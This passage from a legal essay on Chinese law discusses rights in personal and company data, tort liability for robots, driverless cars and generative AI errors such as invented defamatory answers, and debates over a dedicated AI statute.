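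Even a victim who knows whom to sue may not find a lawsuit worthwhile. In *深度伪造商业应用软件的权利侵害及制度因应* ("Rights Infringements and Institutional Responses to Deepfake Commercial Application Software"), Sun Hui (2025) examined 41 judgments on commercial deepfake apps and concluded that civil liability deters too little and that individuals have far fewer resources for a lawsuit than companies. Fixed minimum damages might help. Xu reports that during the drafting of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, some people proposed a minimum of 500 to 1,000 yuan per victim for each incident, but the legislature left it out because it feared the burden on companies. Xu would introduce fixed damages for personality rights violations by generative AI, where mass claims are less likely.

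### Wang's theory of data rights

Personality rights protect the person the data describe, but companies claim the data as an asset. In 2018 Wang asked who owns the data held by individuals, companies and public bodies. He cited the view that data belong to whoever they concern, and that data concerning nobody are a public resource. That view does not settle who owns derived data, which a company produces by processing raw data from many people. Data also have no title deeds, and they fit neither of property law's categories, movables and immovables. The Code did not resolve the question, since Article 127 only refers to whatever other laws provide.

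In *数据何以确权* ("How to Establish Rights in Data"), Wang (2023) distinguishes the sources of data from the processors who collect and organise them, and gives each group different rights in the same data. Chinese scholars call such arrangements a "bundle of rights". Wang built on a December 2022 policy document in which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council avoided the word "ownership" and proposed separate rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to market data products.

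His example is Dianping, a Chinese site for reviews of restaurants and shops. The platform would have a property right in the collection of reviews as a whole. Its users would keep their rights over their account details, spending records and locations. The restaurants could look up, copy and correct what they had supplied, mostly under their contracts with the platform. The algorithm might be a trade secret, and copyright could protect the app's design.

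The platform's property right would let it hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data, and give it a claim to stop others from interfering. Wang defends this right mainly on grounds of labour and incentives. Information vanishes or remains useless unless someone spends money and effort to organise it, and companies will invest more if they can expect a return. Clear rights should also make trade cheaper, because a buyer can find out who is entitled to sell.

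A person's claim limits the company's right because it ranks higher. The company can exclude outsiders but must respect the individual's rights to consent, correction and deletion. A user who validly demands deletion of her location history can insist on it even if the company's dataset loses value. But she cannot claim a share of the revenue or stop the company from licensing the rest. Wang considers the link to her broken once the company has anonymised her information, so it matters a great deal whether the anonymisation works. Article 1038 sets a strict standard, requiring that nobody can identify the person or restore the original information.

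The voice actor's case shows the same order of priority. Wang says a data holder may use its data to train AI models if it respects earlier rights. The media company owned the recordings, but it could not authorise an AI copy of the voice without Yin's consent. The court based this result on the Code's rules on voice and did not need a separate property right in data.

### Objections to property in data

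Zhou Hanhua, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks such a right would be useless at best. In *数据确权的误区* ("Misconceptions about Establishing Rights in Data"), Zhou (2023) distinguishes two ways of protecting an entitlement: a property rule, under which outsiders must buy permission in advance, and a liability rule, under which they may go ahead and pay compensation afterwards. Zhou argues that only a liability rule can work for data, because so many parties generate and use it at once that bargaining in advance is impractical. Chinese law already gives companies at least liability-rule protection. Between 2016 and mid-2021, courts in Zhejiang province concluded 14 intellectual property cases about data, ten of them by judgment, and found unfair competition in nine.

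Zhou also expects a bundle of rights to cause a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many people can veto the use of a resource that it goes to waste. Zhou compares this to patents that overlap until every inventor can block another. In 2017 the European Union considered a property right for data producers but dropped the idea after wide opposition, including from businesses.

Wang answers that ordinary users would not receive property rights in data. They would keep their existing claims over personal information, and only the processor would gain a new right. This is a good reply to the fear that millions of users could veto the use of data, but a weaker one where several companies have processed the same data. Wang adds that companies without legal rights in their data will protect it with technical barriers, which isolate data further. He would allow fair use without the company's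 permission and use competition law against monopolies, if necessary by forcing a company to grant access.

He finds existing law inadequate because unfair competition law covers only disputes between competing businesses and leaves judges to apply very general clauses. It also gives banks no way to judge whether data are good security for a loan. Copyright requires originality, which a plain collection of facts may lack. The Zhejiang figures suggest that companies do well against rivals who copy their data, but they do not measure whether uncertainty prevents sales or loans, and Wang provides no measurements of this either. Both men cite the EU's Data Act, which gives rights to the users who generate data and imposes duties on the companies that hold them. The Act therefore supports Wang's treatment of sources better than his proposed right for processors.

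Others accept property in data but reject the bundle. Liu Wenjie (2023), in *数据产权的法律表达* ("The Legal Expression of Property Rights in Data"), would give the producer one comprehensive right from which narrower rights could derive. Yang Dong and Bai Yin (2023), in *数据"利益束"* ("The 'Bundle of Interests' in Data"), would replace exclusive rights with a flexible "bundle of interests" because they think exclusivity hinders circulation.

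Wang Liming's treatment of users has drawn criticism from the other direction. He denies them property in the data they generate because it arises automatically in daily life, without extra labour. That is plausible for location records but not for restaurant reviews, which take work to write. Shen Weixing (2025), in *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系* ("On the Rights and Duties of Data Sources and Data Processors"), would let sources hold, use, profit from and dispose of their original data. Wang Nian (2025), in *数据来源者权利及其实现* ("The Rights of Data Sources and Their Realisation"), objects that protecting only prior rights overlooks how sources and processors create data together, and proposes a right of fair use for the sources. In *个人信息权益与数据产权的关系释论* ("On the Relationship between Personal Information Rights and Data Property Rights"), Wang Nian (2026) goes further and treats the two rights as parallel,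 without absolute priority for the individual. That would weaken the part of Wang Liming's model that best protects the person.

The legislature has not chosen between these proposals. *数据权属确认的实践表白、规范留白与制度补白* (2026) ("Practice, Gaps and Remedies in Confirming Data Ownership") studies 190 judgments, finds no clear rule on which interest in data comes first, and favours the bundle model as a remedy. In *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计* ("Justifying and Designing an Independent Right in Company Data"), Zhang Anyi (2026) blames the lack of progress on continuing disagreement among scholars and judges about what kind of right a company has in its data.

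## Liability for harm by AI and proposals for an AI law

Whether a person harmed by AI receives compensation depends largely on whom they can sue and what they have to prove. The Civil Code's default rule is fault liability. Under Article 1165(1), a defendant is liable for harm it causes only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and the victim normally has to prove this. Product liability is stricter. The producer of a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes even if it took all reasonable care, so the victim has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, but not fault. Chinese law also has an intermediate form, presumed fault, in which the defendant has to prove that it was not at fault. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* (2026), presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where the law specifically provides for them.

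### Robots and driverless cars

Wang had few accidents to draw on in 2018. In 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen factory struck a 21-year-old worker who was installing it and crushed him against a metal plate. In 2016, a robot at a technology fair in Shenzhen smashed the glass of a display stand without instruction and injured one person.

Wang held that the inventor of a robot's program should be liable for harm the robot causes. He thought it too simple to hold the producer liable because a robot is a manufactured product, since a robot runs on its own algorithms. The producer of an ordinary product is easy to trace, but several people or companies may have written a robot's program together, and the victim can then hardly tell whom to sue.

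Wang partly created this difficulty himself. Under product liability, the victim does not need to find out who supplied the faulty code. The victim can sue the company that made the finished robot, and that company can recover the money from the supplier. The passage also weakens his argument that robots need no personhood because existing statutes already deal with the harm they cause. If those statutes often leave the victim without an identifiable defendant, existing law is less adequate than he assumed.

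For driverless cars, Wang distinguished two causes of an accident. If the car has a technical fault, he thought the victim should be able to claim damages from the driver under the tort and road traffic statutes. If the driving software fails, he thought it unfair and too harsh to hold the driver wholly liable, but he left open how to divide the liability. The distinction is partly reasonable, since a driver can have the brakes checked but cannot inspect the software. But when a car fails to stop for a pedestrian, the cause may be a dirty camera, a bad program or both, and the pedestrian's family cannot tell which. The first rule also cannot apply to a car without a driver.

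Wang's proposal for a new kind of compulsory liability insurance for driverless vehicles avoids much of this trouble, because an insurer can pay the victim before anyone establishes what went wrong. He did not say who should buy the insurance. He also had no precedent to follow. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, but the company settled with the family and no court ruled on liability.

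The Supreme People's Court addressed the question on 7 September 2026 in 24 articles of guidance, *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*. The Opinions tell judges across the country how to apply existing law to AI and create no new law. Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* ("Translating Rules") that AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability. Judges decide whether such a product is defective by considering its nature and purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. The injured pedestrian can therefore sue the carmaker over bad software without finding the programmer. Proving the defect may still be hard if the car's behaviour has changed since it left the factory.

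### Why fault liability for generative AI

In 2018 Wang had also left open who should be liable when an AI system infringes intellectual property. He mentioned the producer and seller, under product liability, and the machine's owner. He later chose fault liability for generative AI, a position for which Xu cites his *生成式人工智能侵权的法律应对* (2023) ("Legal Responses to Infringement by Generative AI"). Fault liability fits his earlier wish to leave the technology room to develop. Cheng Xiao's *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026) ("Tort Liability for Infringement of the Right to Reputation by Generative AI") cites a 2025 article by Wang on determining fault for the view that courts should judge a provider by the technology available at the time. Wang's 2026 article in *Guangdong Social Sciences* (广东社会科学) is a sequel on the same risks and possible responses.

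The Hangzhou Internet Court made the same choice in the case of the chatbot that promised a user 100,000 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, the court reasoned that a generative AI system is a service, not a product. This follows the wording of the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which define a service provider as anyone who offers a generative AI service to users. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that the court also reasoned that generative AI has no specific purpose and no quality standard against which it could practically be tested. In the court's view, the provider cannot properly foresee or control the output, the output does not normally pose a high risk, and strict liability could burden the provider unreasonably.

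These reasons are good for a general chatbot that makes a mistake about a university. They apply less well to a chatbot sold for one purpose, such as giving medical advice, where a standard of quality is easier to imagine. The claim about risk is also open to doubt. Xu describes an American lawsuit over a boy who shot himself after talking for about a year with a character on Character.AI.

Xu adds that product liability would generally apply if the same kind of system ran a humanoid robot. The Supreme People's Court also distinguishes AI with a physical form from AI that produces digital information, and it makes fault liability the default for all AI torts. According to Zhao, the court explained that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. The distinction is easy to apply, but the same dangerous advice from the same model could fall under different rules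 depending on whether it is delivered through a phone or a robot.

In a 2024 article, Xu rejected fault liability entirely and argued for liability without fault. But in the 2025 article he argues that awards should usually be low, because a provider rarely intends the harm and only the user in the conversation sees the output. A provider might then lose more cases than under Wang's rule but pay little in each.

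### A false answer about an actor

Cheng uses the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether an actor was punished for tax evasion. The chatbot falsely replies that he was. Since the chatbot is not a person in law, the actor has to find a human being or a company to sue.

Cheng argues that a chatbot's answer is the provider's own act. The provider influences the answer by choosing and labelling the training data and by designing the algorithms and the model, whereas a company that merely hosts a user's post has no part in writing it. The regulations also require the provider to act against false and harmful content. Cheng does not hold the provider liable for every error, because the user, a third party or the limits of the technology may have contributed.

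The actor must next show that the statement reached someone else, because reputation is what other people think of him. One person is enough, and Cheng cites Wang's treatise on personality rights, among other works, for this rule. The user read the answer, so this condition is met. If the actor had asked the question himself and nobody else had seen the reply, Cheng would generally find no publication. He makes an exception when others are quite likely to get the same answer, as they may be when the question is about a famous person.

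The wording of the question matters too. A user who asks for a story in which a named man commits a robbery knows that the result is fiction, but one who asks what crimes the man has committed expects facts. Xu also considers whether anyone believes a chatbot that carries a warning about its mistakes. Because people increasingly do, he would treat a false answer as preliminary evidence of damage to reputation and let the provider try to disprove it.

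Fault is likely to be the hardest part of the actor's claim to prove. Cheng argues that a provider that breaks a statutory duty meant to prevent false output is negligent for that reason alone. But these duties concern the precautions a provider takes, so a false answer does not by itself prove a breach. If the provider has complied, the court asks whether the provider could have prevented the error with the technology of the time, a standard Cheng takes from Wang. A provider may therefore be negligent for an invented conviction that would have been excusable in 2023 if better methods have since come into common use.

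Cheng also distinguishes answers produced with a web search from those produced without one. If the model relies only on its training, the court should allow for the difficulty of eliminating made-up statements. If the model searches the web, the provider resembles a newspaper that repeats other people's reports and has to make reasonable checks. The provider has done enough if the answer gives real web addresses that support the statement, even if the pages are wrong. If the addresses do not exist, the provider is negligent.

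Wang's standard protects providers from impossible demands, but the actor cannot see how the model was trained or what its makers could have done better. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) proposes a partial remedy in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* ("Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information"). Zhu would presume fault when the defendant is a processor of personal information, unless the defendant disproves it, and keep ordinary fault liability for everyone else. The Personal Information Protection Law already contains such a presumption. A false tax conviction attached to a real name is arguably personal information, so the actor might do better suing under that law than over his reputation.

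Courts have ruled both ways on invented information. The provider won in Hangzhou, but the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, *People's Court Daily* (人民法院报, 2026), mentions a case in which the court held a provider liable after its chatbot invented a criminal charge. An invented crime does more harm to a person than an invented campus, and the regulations require providers to respect other people's reputations.

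Even if the provider was not at fault, the actor can demand that it stop, because Article 995 does not require fault for that claim. He can also ask it to correct the record. Xu suggests that the provider send a correction to the users who received the false answer, if it can identify them at a reasonable cost, or publish one on its site. A user who spreads the story without making reasonable checks is liable for a separate act of publication, and Xu would not hold the provider liable for the resulting losses.

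### Notice and removal

Articles 1195 to 1197 of the Code protect internet platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform becomes liable if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing, or if it failed to act promptly after the victim notified it. If a chatbot's provider can rely on the same protection, it is not liable to the actor for the first false answer and becomes responsible only once he complains.

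Cheng says that a generative AI provider cannot rely on the notice rule, because the rule exists for companies that transmit or store other people's words and the provider is answering for its own. Xu disagrees in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* (2024) ("On the Application of the Notification Rule in the Scenario of Generative AI Infringement"). He reads the rule as a ground for imposing liability rather than an exemption from it, so he thinks it can apply directly. After a complaint, the provider would have to prevent the model from producing the same content again for a limited time, as far as its business model and the state of the technology allow. The Interim Measures do not settle the matter, since they define the provider as offering a service but also give it the responsibilities of a producer of online content.

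The Supreme People's Court adopted part of each view. *People's Court Daily* reported in *以人为本智能向善* ("People First, AI for Good", 2026) that the notice rule applies to generative AI by reference, meaning with suitable changes. A provider that does not promptly stop the infringing output after a complaint is liable for the harm. The user who innocently asked about the actor's taxes did nothing wrong, but a user who deliberately provokes the output with infringing prompts is liable. In that case, the victim can also hold the provider responsible if it ignored a notice, according to *China Youth Daily* (中国青年报, 2026).

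The guidance leaves unclear whether a provider can be liable for harm that occurs before anyone complains. The better reading is that it can, because Article 3 of the Opinions makes fault the general test, and a provider can be careless before it receives a complaint. Otherwise the actor would bear the harm from the first false answer, however poor the provider's precautions had been.

The Guangzhou Internet Court had already decided a copyright case in this way in February 2024. The plaintiff held rights in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and the defendant ran a website that produced pictures of the character on request. The court held the defendant liable because it had neglected precautions that a provider can take in advance. The defendant had offered no channel for complaints, had not warned users against infringement and had not labelled the pictures as AI output. In *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*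 ("A Study of Copyright Infringement by Generative AI"), Wu Nan (2025) discusses the ruling and argues that it is reasonable to hold AI providers liable when they neglect their duty of care.

The Hangzhou Internet Court decided another Ultraman dispute, and the appeal court upheld its decision, according to Reking Chen's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*. Under the test of fault that Cheng quotes from the judgment, a provider has taken reasonable care if it can show that the ordinary attention of its industry would not have revealed the infringement, or that it took the precautions the technology of the time allowed. Cheng cites Wang for a similar standard, but here the provider has to bring the evidence. The test could also let a whole industry keep its own standard low, although the court also considered whether a safer design was feasible and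 what it would cost.

The Guangzhou court awarded 10,000 yuan, including the plaintiff's expenses. Xu thinks that even this may have been partly punitive if the site had produced few pictures. He accepts that an award of that size will not make a large company redesign its model. AI can slightly harm many people, few of whom will sue, so he concludes that administrative penalties have to provide the deterrence that damages cannot.

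Ding Xiaodong (2025), a colleague of Wang's at Renmin, would change tort law itself. *从网络、个人信息到人工智能* ("From the Internet, Personal Information to Artificial Intelligence") argues that traditional tort law was made for small-scale, intentional wrongs. For digital harms, Ding wants courts to focus less on individual fault and causation and more on allocating responsibility to deter harm and protect whole groups. Wang's standard can also push companies to improve, since it becomes stricter as the technology improves, but only if enough victims sue. The Guangzhou award suggests that most would not find suing worth the trouble. An objection to Ding's proposal is that a judge hearing one person's claim has little evidence about the welfare of everyone else, which a regulator is better placed to collect.

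### One AI law or several

In his 2018 essay, Wang asked legislators for specific rules to stop AI systems from illegally collecting, leaking and selling personal information, and for clear rights in data. He also wanted the law to regulate algorithms, such as software that judges people's creditworthiness by how often they cancel online orders. Such judgments could seriously affect their finances. Finally, he proposed an insurance scheme for driverless cars.

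Wang wanted lawyers to study and predict changes early instead of waiting for the technology to mature. His guiding principle was that law should promote the healthy development of AI and remove its harmful side effects. The essay does not propose a separate AI statute. Wang expected the Civil Code to address AI and so become "a civil code of the 21st century". The Code has rules on forged images and on voices, but no special rules for driverless cars or algorithms.

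Other scholars have since drafted complete AI statutes. One group published a scholars' draft of an AI law in 2024. Another has published three versions of a Model AI Law, which *Legal Daily* (法治日报, 2025) dates to August 2023, April 2024 and March 2025. According to the introduction to a forum by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"), support for legislation is the mainstream academic view, but scholars still disagree about its aims, structure and detailed rules.

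According to Xu's summary, the scholars' draft would presume fault for "critical" AI and keep ordinary fault liability for the rest, while version 2.0 of the Model Law would use presumed fault. Both would help victims more than the default rule that Wang favours for generative AI. The scholars' draft is more cautious because it changes the burden of proof only for some systems, but it would give companies a reason to argue in every serious case that their system was not critical.

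Mei Xiaying (2025) doubts that it is time for a single AI statute. In *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law"), Mei argues that legislators have not yet changed their way of thinking, that law responds to technology slowly and within limits, and that a unified law needs its own subject and methods. Mei proposes to base it on two ideas, deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines. Without such a foundation, the law could simply repeat the Code and the data statutes.

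Chinese officials have moved towards an AI law but have not completed one. According to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*, *Legal Daily* reported on its front page in June 2025 that several members of the National People's Congress had proposed drafting such a law. That year the legislature also added an article to the Cybersecurity Law on support for AI research, ethical rules and risk monitoring. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better AI legislation and for rules on the responsibilities of developers, operators and users. According to an essay in *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), a Hong Kong journal, by June 2026 China had committed to more research on AI legislation and was going to move on to drafting. When the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions that September, its press office said that the country still had no dedicated AI law.

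For now, China is largely following the approach Wang took in 2018, in which courts apply the Code and a few special statutes to new facts. Under the court's guidance, fault liability is the default only where no statute provides otherwise, so a new statute could change the rule. If the legislature enacted the liability rule in the scholars' draft, a presumption of fault would replace that default for critical AI, and the Code would continue to govern other cases.
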